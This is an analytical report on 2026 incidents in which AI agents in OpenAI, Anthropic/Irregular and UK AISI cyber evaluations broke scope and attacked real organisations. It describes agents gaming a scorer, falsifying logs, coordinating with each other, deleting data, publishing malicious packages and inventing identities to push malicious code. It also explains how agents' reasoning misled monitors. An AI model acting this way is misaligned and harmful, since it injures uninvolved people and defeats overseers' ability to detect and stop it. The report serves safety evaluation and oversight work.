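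The agreement with OpenAI limited the review to seven questions about the agents' behaviour and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs or the effectiveness of its safeguards, so it can't show why the 27 June alert led to nothing or whether the new controls will work. The researchers could not run the internal model themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text and allowed only thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning.

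The researchers also had far too much material to read, so they relied for most of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. This used an estimated $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and the researchers caught several errors and expect that others remain. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore careful estimates that may be wrong. The researchers took no payment. They say they worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

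The agents experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and the two accounts of the results are hard to reconcile. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which some recorded outputs were false. These falsifications were all small, obvious tests, and OpenAI may be referring to a different set of logs. Still, the agents were learning to change their logs, which a supervision argument usually treats as a fixed record of what happened.

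### Why the agents left their task

Before the incident, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. In Wijk and colleagues' account, an agent that can't solve its task looks for other ways to get a passing score. Because the tasks involve flaws in published software, an obvious idea is to download other versions of that software, and this led agents to the package service and to each other.

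Some of the tasks probably have no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Thirty per cent of 898 is 269, which is more than the 198 that no model had solved. The two figures may count different things, but if they don't, some answers that OpenAI had scored as correct must have come by an unintended route. This is possible because OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agent got its answer.

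OpenAI also found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the message board. It had given some models a far larger allowance than its products permit, to measure their upper limit. A longer run gives an agent more time both to come across the board and to get frustrated with its task, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

Unsolvable tasks explain how the agents started looking, but not why they kept going. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had a way to produce the correct answer to any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers. But the agents had read the benchmark's published paper and expected a stricter scorer that would also check their method. They spent most of the following days trying to fool a check that did not exist. The researchers had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined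 the attack during its busiest hour. It marked 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's first statement had described only the search for information that would let the models cheat.

The agents had also learned in training to probe their surroundings and exploit what they found when a tool was missing or broken, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. This behaviour and serious unauthorised communication between agents both increased over at least one of the training runs that produced the internal model. Messages between agents then weakened their remaining doubts. One agent had decided that attacking a real company was outside its task, but when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission.

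Any evaluator can check a benchmark for tasks that nothing has ever solved, and either remove them or give the agent a way to report that it is stuck. OpenAI now says it rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The same problem will come up in paid penetration tests, where a client with a well-defended network has, in effect, set the agent a task with no solution. Unless "I found no way in" is an acceptable result, the agent has a reason to look for a way in through somebody else's systems.

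### Tests run with hindsight

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether its existing protections would have made a difference. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products instead of the sparse ones it uses for research. The technical report names ChatGPT's harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. OpenAI also replayed some of the July runs through a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. That model would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

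These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence for a safety case. OpenAI calls the first two preliminary. As for the third, OpenAI says that while reviewing old transcripts, it used what the investigation had taught it to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the current monitor benefits from that work, the July incident is not a fair test of it. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for this result. A monitor that alerted staff about every run would have caught July's agents too, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it.

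Even a perfect alert helps only if it leads to action. The 27 June alert reached people two weeks before the breach, but the run continued.

The hundredfold reduction describes the average agent, but the harm in July depended on a few. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to find and share the Hugging Face credentials. Fewer agents would probably have moved more slowly, and the message board might never have formed, so the real benefit, which nobody has measured, could be larger than this estimate. Good behaviour in a test also does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's later alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

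### The new controls

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes. It also paused some of its training for two weeks. Its new design now assumes that agents may find unknown flaws and take over any one machine or service. High-risk or untrusted code written by models must run in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole separate computer, whereas containers on the same machine share the core of one operating system. Two separate layers of network isolation surround the virtual machine, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster of machines, so breaking the first should not open the second. OpenAI has also begun regularly using its own models to attack the sandboxes. This partly addresses the problem with the original evidence, because the tester is now closer in ability to the agent under test.

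The new sandboxes prevent high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through other systems, but some may still use a cached internet service for specific purposes. In May, agents used the web cache then in place to write to Hugging Face and set up a relay for further requests. The safety case for the new sandboxes would have to show why agents won't escape through the cached service.

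The rules for stopping a run have changed more than the sandbox has. OpenAI now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the run, which reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule it should have been paused, since the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. The two 30-minute limits add up to an hour, which would also have been quick enough on 19 July, when agents began reading OpenAI's secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert.

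The rule still depends on someone answering the page and being willing to interrupt an expensive experiment. As of the August report, OpenAI was working on tools that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded, and on written rules about who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. Much of this work was unfinished.

OpenAI's new safety monitoring also has a compute cost, which The Next Web reports as 20% in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Of the safeguards missing in July, monitoring is the one whose absence is easiest to explain, and its cost will create pressure to make exceptions.

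The monitors depend on models writing down what they are doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including by scientists at Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designs its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The July agents were frank in their reasoning even while they tried to deceive the scorer, which made them unusually easy to study. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

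## Tests run with Irregular, 2026: an internet connection nobody had noticed

OpenAI's agents escaped by breaking a barrier that otherwise worked. After OpenAI announced this, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that its models had also broken into real companies, through an internet connection that nobody knew was open. Irregular had built the test environment. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked carefully enough to discover that they did.

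### One open connection, four developers

Irregular simulates company networks to measure whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack. The company's August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes thousands of runs before each model's release, usually with a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the company had not configured the isolation controls for these tests and that it fixed the mistake the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

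In one exercise, Irregular also mistakenly gave the fictional target company a name that matched a real web domain. It usually checks for such matches, but the check missed this little-known site. The match would have been harmless on a closed network, but with the connection open, a model searching for its target could find a real business.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four of those six runs involved the same company, the one with the matching name. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The first two organisations it managed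 to contact hadn't noticed anything.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment of the models' behaviour and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Runs | Why it left the exercise | What it made of the real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | It had made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
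| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It couldn't find the hidden text on the simulated target | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | It tried to reach the target through a public software registry | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped |

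Three other developers had the same problem with Irregular's tests. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such incidents on his blog, quotes their statements. OpenAI said one of its models had exploited a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. A Meta spokesperson said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's Muse Spark model access to the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another company's systems.

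Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had got into the systems of three organisations in May, using passwords it had guessed or found in public. Google said that in each case the model stopped once it determined that the company was real. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, points out that Google had published no technical report, so outsiders can't check how far Gemini went or what made it stop.

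### What three Claude models did when the target looked real

Opus 4.7 carried on, although its written reasoning in all four runs showed that it had recognised that the system was real. In two of the runs it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. It downloaded user data, and in one run it deleted an account.

Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. It had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, because a document in the exercise suggested that the fictional company would install it. Early on it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that the internet was fake because it didn't recognise the authorities vouching for the websites' identities and because the systems gave the year as 2026. Both were genuine. When security companies'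 scanners began installing the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

After its target shut down, the internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a complete replica. It then broke into one company's systems. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

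In July Anthropic observed that only the newest of the three models had stopped unprompted. It called the pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified because each model faced a different exercise and saw different signs that its target was real, so the mistake was not equally hard for each to notice. Even if age made no difference, three models would rank from worst to best in order of age one time in six by chance.

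The newest model's restraint was also partly luck. Anthropic reran it many times from the point where it had stopped, for up to ten actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. Later tests, which put every model through the same simulated exercise, showed no steady improvement. Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs and Mythos 5 in 82%, while the newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour in these tests, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce.

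### Operational failure or alignment failure

Anthropic first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told its models that they could not reach the internet, although no barrier stopped them, and had asked them to attack something. Cyber ranges often contain realistic details, so a website that looked real was not clear proof that it was.

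This explanation is hard to reconcile with the effort Mythos 5 put into publishing its package. To register with PyPI it needed an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a number, failed, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. It committed to the plan at around its 67th action and published the package at around its 1,400th. The package then ran on 15 real machines, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic conceded in the July statement that a human participant would probably have realised this was no longer an exercise.

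Mythos 5 kept going, but a model convinced that everything was staged might have done the same, so in September Anthropic tested whether that belief was driving the behaviour. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about 1% of the time. Anthropic then went back to the moment when the model committed to its plan and edited the transcript to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, weakening it should have made the attack less common.

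Mythos 5 dropped its plan to upload the package only when a line stated unambiguously that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

Anthropic withdrew its July reading because of this work, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. It now describes two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue) and recklessness (a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal). It still thinks none of the incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network, which seems right. The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies but not what they did there, and closing it doesn't change the models.

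One of Anthropic's training decisions probably contributed. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a blocked task can't be done, and another without them. Staff found the second much more usable, so Anthropic released it, a decision it now calls a mistake. A client hiring a penetration testing agent would have no way of knowing about a choice like this, although a behaviour argument could depend on it.

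The January incident fits the operational reading better. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up as soon as it realised its target was gone, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried seven more times during the run. But it never questioned whether it had permission to attack the machines it found.

### What a behaviour argument has to establish

A behaviour argument for a penetration test depends on four claims, and the Claude incidents provide evidence against relying on any of them untested.

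- The agent knows what is in scope. Irregular says its instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses, but Anthropic says none of its prompts limited where Claude could search.
- The agent notices when it reaches something outside the scope. Opus 4.7 saw that its target was real, but when Anthropic replayed key moments, it questioned ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.
- The agent acts on what it notices. Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package might be a real attack, and published it.
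- The agent does this on every run. The research model's stop was a rare outcome in replays.

Anthropic considered two possibilities for what the 5.5% figure might mean over a longer run. If each decision to stop is fairly independent of the last, the model will probably stop eventually. For example, with an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, half of all runs would have stopped after about 120 actions. If the decisions are strongly correlated, a run that doesn't stop early might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and in either case the model would have plenty of time to do damage.

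Unlike these exercises, a paid penetration test always has real targets. An agent that stopped whenever a system looked real would be useless to the client, so the agent has to check whether it has permission. The most relevant experiment is therefore the one on Opus 4.7, which took some action against the real company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business left this almost unchanged at 67%. A banner on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data and changed nothing. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

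This is encouraging because rules of engagement can include such a note. But the effect may fade as the agent works. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the scope immediately before its next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. With three of its own turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped 40% of the time. A scope written at the top of a prompt may have little influence after several hours, so the harness would need to repeat it or, better, check every destination itself.

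Neither method of testing gives strong evidence about a new agent. Replays start in the middle of a run in which the model has already misbehaved, which may encourage it to continue. In simulations, a model that decides the environment is fake is correct, so its actions may not show what it would do on real systems. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake, and nobody can ethically repeat the test on real companies that haven't agreed to it.

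### What a search of the logs can show

Developers can also argue from experience, citing many runs of an agent with no recorded incidents. Anthropic found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If it had found none, it could have been 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 47,000. This bound comes from the rule of three, which assumes that runs are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of an incident. The probability that *n* runs pass without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

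Even this would be only moderately reassuring, because Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a single release. At a rate of 1 in 47,000, another 10,000 runs would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one incident.

The rule also assumes that the logs are complete. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the January incident among them in August, while gathering material for outside reviewers at METR. If the January incident had been the only one, the first search would have found nothing in 141,006 runs, and the calculated bound would still have been 1 in 47,000. Raftari concludes that the credibility of an audit is limited by its coverage.

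The bound also depends on how many of the incidents in the logs the search catches. If it catches only a fraction *s*, the bound becomes 3/(*s* × *n*), so a search that misses half of them doubles the bound to about 1 in 23,500. A search of hacking logs can easily miss incidents, because the logs are full of attacks the testers wanted. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

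The model's reasoning can also make the search miss problems. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model had repeatedly written that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The research model's reasoning instead helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. A reviewer should probably search the logs both with and without the reasoning.

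NIST found that its AI tools for reviewing transcripts identified shortcuts more reliably when it gave them the intended solution to each task. A laboratory may not have the intended solutions to a contractor's exercises. Anthropic still isn't sure whether Irregular meant the package on PyPI to be a valid way to solve the task.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is limited evidence that the search catches most incidents, because one that catches only 47% would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The people who designed the search also knew what the four looked like. A fairer test would hide invented incidents in the logs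 and count how many the searchers find.

Dividing 3 by 481 million gives a misleadingly small bound, because most of those transcripts come from work in which such an attack was never likely. The most useful denominator is the number of runs in the same kind of environment with the same kind of task. Even the 141,006 runs may include many with no live connection, and four of the six bad runs came from a single exercise, so they were hardly independent.

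The September finding covered only incidents of similar or greater severity, so it didn't rule out milder ones. Anthropic's review later found some, which Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam.

METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Using that result to put an upper bound on the rate of such incidents would require knowing how many runs METR scanned and how often its scan would catch a real incident.

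### Who answers for a contractor's network

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its contractor, but said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Meta's spokesperson blamed Irregular. Irregular said the incident was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

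Each company controlled part of what went wrong. Irregular ran the network and chose the fictional names. Anthropic wrote the prompt, supplied models without their usual cyber safeguards and could have read the transcripts as they came in. Either could have tested the connection. A safety case for tests like these should name one party responsible for the claim that the network is closed, and everyone who relies on that claim should see the evidence for it. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which would at least expose a misunderstanding before the run begins.

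Nobody involved noticed the incidents as they happened. US Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

Four developers had used Irregular and were exposed to the same mistakes, so none of them could treat the others' use of it as independent evidence that its network was sealed. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, OpenAI and Meta followed in early August, and Google waited until September, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said it had not thought the hacks warranted disclosure, because Gemini had caused no harm and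 had stopped.

Irregular's disclosures were less informative than its clients'. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 7 August the company declined to say whether other clients had been affected, although according to Constantin it had already told Google. Irregular's August post said it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers, but Google had not yet made any.

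The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found three explanations in the post for the name clash: a failed check, an obscure domain and the possibility that domains are registered after an exercise is written. Irregular proposes to recheck names continually, which would help only with the last. Woodward also complained that the post gave no dates for the fixes and named nobody responsible for them, so an outsider couldn't tell whether Irregular had made them.

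An outside review can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation, with an option to extend it, and let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and discuss confidential matters with staff. This access is considerably broader than what OpenAI gave its outside researchers. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic was also giving METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

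### What Anthropic changed before outside tests resumed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Before resuming outside tests, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

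The testers must check the boundary before every evaluation. By default the sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. They should also have the tested model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. This should happen under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. These escape tests produce the evidence that the July containment argument lacked. Anthropic recommends running them at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

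The prompt must state what is in and out of scope, and phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody leaves a connection open. In that case, a statement such as "You do not have internet access" would be false and give the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as a simulation.

Testers must also confirm that each exercise has a solution, which some of OpenAI's ExploitGym tasks probably lacked. This check would not have been enough in two of the four incidents, because the exercises became impossible after they had started. The research model's target shut down partway through, and the early Opus 4.6 broke its own target. Agents also need a working way to stop. In replays where Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of discovering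 that its target was gone.

During the run, a monitor given the scope must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, end the exercise if the model leaves the scope, and alert a person. For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. It found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents, though, like OpenAI, it had hindsight.

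Anthropic's existing tools would have been less useful. The filters that protect its public models would have blocked the three incidents it tested, but the instructions for almost any hacking exercise also trigger them, so testers can't leave them on. Another filter, which stops Anthropic's coding agent from taking dangerous actions, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's. The research model's run looked much like an ordinary exercise, which Anthropic had set that filter to allow.

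Some evaluations need the internet, because real attackers use it. Anthropic doesn't rule out running these on unreleased models. It says it will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

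## The UK AI Security Institute, July 2026: internet access granted on purpose

AISI deliberately opened its test network to the internet, whereas Anthropic and Irregular did not know that theirs was open. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations used that access against people who had nothing to do with the test, and one agent spent more than a day trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Because the access was intentional and no barrier failed, the main question is whether AISI should have allowed it. AISI acknowledges in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

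### What AISI set up, and why

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in total. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took part, each agent had to act as a cybersecurity expert, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final piece of hidden text.

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines to keep them away from its other systems. It gave them open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and they needed to download tools. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which developers allow trusted testers to do. AISI calls these choices common practice in frontier evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time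 but no longer is.

The virtual machines protected AISI from the agents, but nothing similar protected the public. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines or attack AISI. Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, and he found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were off. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents it had told to attack something had the loosest network controls.

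Because no containment argument covered outsiders, their safety depended on how the agents behaved. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it gave no rule about using the internet. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed one. A human tester would probably have understood that strangers' systems on the internet were off limits, but an agent looking for a way in could treat any system the prompt did not forbid as allowed.

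### Ten runs out of 122

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The intervals below are 95% ranges calculated with the Wilson method, which is standard for proportions from small samples.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | Share of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
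| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The share of runs is more informative than the number of actions, because most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent pursuing one plan. The gap between the two models is probably real. If both were equally likely to stray, a split at least this lopsided against Mythos 5 would occur only about 2% of the time.

These calculations assume that the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol's one bad run involved an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. OpenAI's agents had met through a shared package service, whereas AISI's could meet anywhere on the internet. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the table shows, and Sol might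 have had no bad runs if it had been tested alone.

The zero for the other five models is weak evidence about any one of them. If they shared the 44 runs evenly, each had about nine, and a model as prone to stray as Mythos 5 would have about a one in eight chance of not straying in nine runs.

Anthropic's search of its own logs had found six bad runs in 141,006, a rate about 2,000 times lower than AISI's 10 in 122. Many of Anthropic's runs may have had no live internet connection, so its rate is a poor guide to how often bad runs occur when every agent has one.

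### What the agents did, and who stopped them

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, apparently because it mistakenly believed the project was connected to the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and had a second false identity vouch for the code. Willison reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report that covers 34.5 hours of the episode.

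Agents also sent harmful files and misleading messages directly to people, and hid instructions where they expected other people's AI coding tools to read them. In its one bad run, GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside companies and made a server carrying attack code reachable from the internet. The set-up didn't work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that anyone's system contacted the server.

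A human maintainer recognised the malicious code and refused it, though a less careful or busier one might have approved it. A member of the public, also suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly had access. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that several cases came close and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it. These people did not know they were part of a government test. AISI could not have listed their caution as a control in a safety case, because it had no evidence of it beforehand and no agreement with them.

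### An alarm from outside the test

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that later that day AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

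AISI decided to stop the agents and did so within an hour of the alert. This was a much better response than OpenAI's in June, when staff understood an alert and let the run continue. But the people affected were exposed from the agents' first unsanctioned action, so the total exposure includes the time taken to notice as well as the time to decide and stop. AISI took up to three days to notice, two of them a weekend.

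AISI noticed the behaviour partly by luck, because the agent used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, the code-sharing site where the project was hosted. Ordinary traffic to GitHub would have looked like an agent downloading a tool, which is what the access was for. AISI identified the full set of bad runs only afterwards, by scanning and reading transcripts.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, said the summer's incidents had different causes but all lacked monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research company Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment good science and reasonable practice, but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have run from the start. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said detection after the fact would not be enough,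 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

An evaluator that discovers out-of-scope actions afterwards can still notify the people affected, remove what the agents left behind and learn from the transcripts, as AISI did with GitHub's help. Only live monitoring can stop a message before a stranger reads it. AISI now says it is introducing monitors that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

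Such a monitor needs to look at agents' actions more than their explanations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the episode in simulation for AISI and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding its targets were simulated. They warn that such reasoning could make monitoring harder, as it did when Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor in the Irregular case. In this evaluation, a simple rule against opening accounts or writing to anybody outside the range would have worked better than a monitor that interpreted the agents' reasoning. The agents had no need to do either, so the rule could have blocked every attempt with few false alarms.

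Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Those systems weren't monitoring AISI's runs. An outside tester that receives a model without its safeguards has to monitor it or arrange for the developer to do so. OpenAI has promised to review what monitoring it expects from testers and how it assesses their requests for internet access.

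### A judgement past its date

AISI never published a safety case for giving agents internet access, but its explanation shows roughly what the case would have been. The claim was that agents with open access would not harm outsiders. The argument was that they would use the internet to fetch tools, and that a model with alignment training would leave outsiders alone without being told to. The evidence was AISI's experience with earlier models.

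That evidence came from particular models, and later ones may behave differently. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the original run from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. An evaluator who had tested only the other three could have thought the arrangement fairly safe. AISI also repeatedly edited the model's summary of its progress to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but this did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other developers, though less often.

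A safety case should therefore list the conditions that would require it to be reviewed again. Several had already occurred when AISI began this evaluation on 25 July, and AISI recorded most of them in its own publications. The table lists each one with the assumption it weakened.

| Trigger for review | What had happened by 25 July | Assumption it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | AISI was about to test Mythos 5 | Experience with earlier models still applied |
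| A higher test score | Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks that no model could complete before April 2025, as AISI found | An agent that strayed could do little damage |
| A faster trend | In May, AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling faster than before | The judgement would stay valid for a long time |
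| Worse behaviour | On 21 July, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations | Agents would solve the task as intended |
| A new environment | AISI was introducing a new range, and in some runs it misconfigured the prompt | The instructions would work as before |
| An incident elsewhere | On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Agents would attack only assigned targets |

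These triggers are easier to list in hindsight. Two of them came only four days before the test, and few organisations could finish a review that fast. But the higher score and the faster trend had been known for weeks or months. Any one of the triggers could have prompted AISI to ask whether agents that needed to download tools also needed to post on the internet.

The table ties each trigger to the claim it affects, so the owner only has to recheck that claim. A higher score, for example, means rechecking how much damage an agent could do, but not whether the virtual machines are sound. Rewriting the whole case each time would be impractical with six triggers in a few months.

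An expiry date covers changes that nobody thought to list. It also means internet access ends on that date if everyone is too busy to renew it. Without an expiry date, an old judgement stays in force until somebody challenges it.

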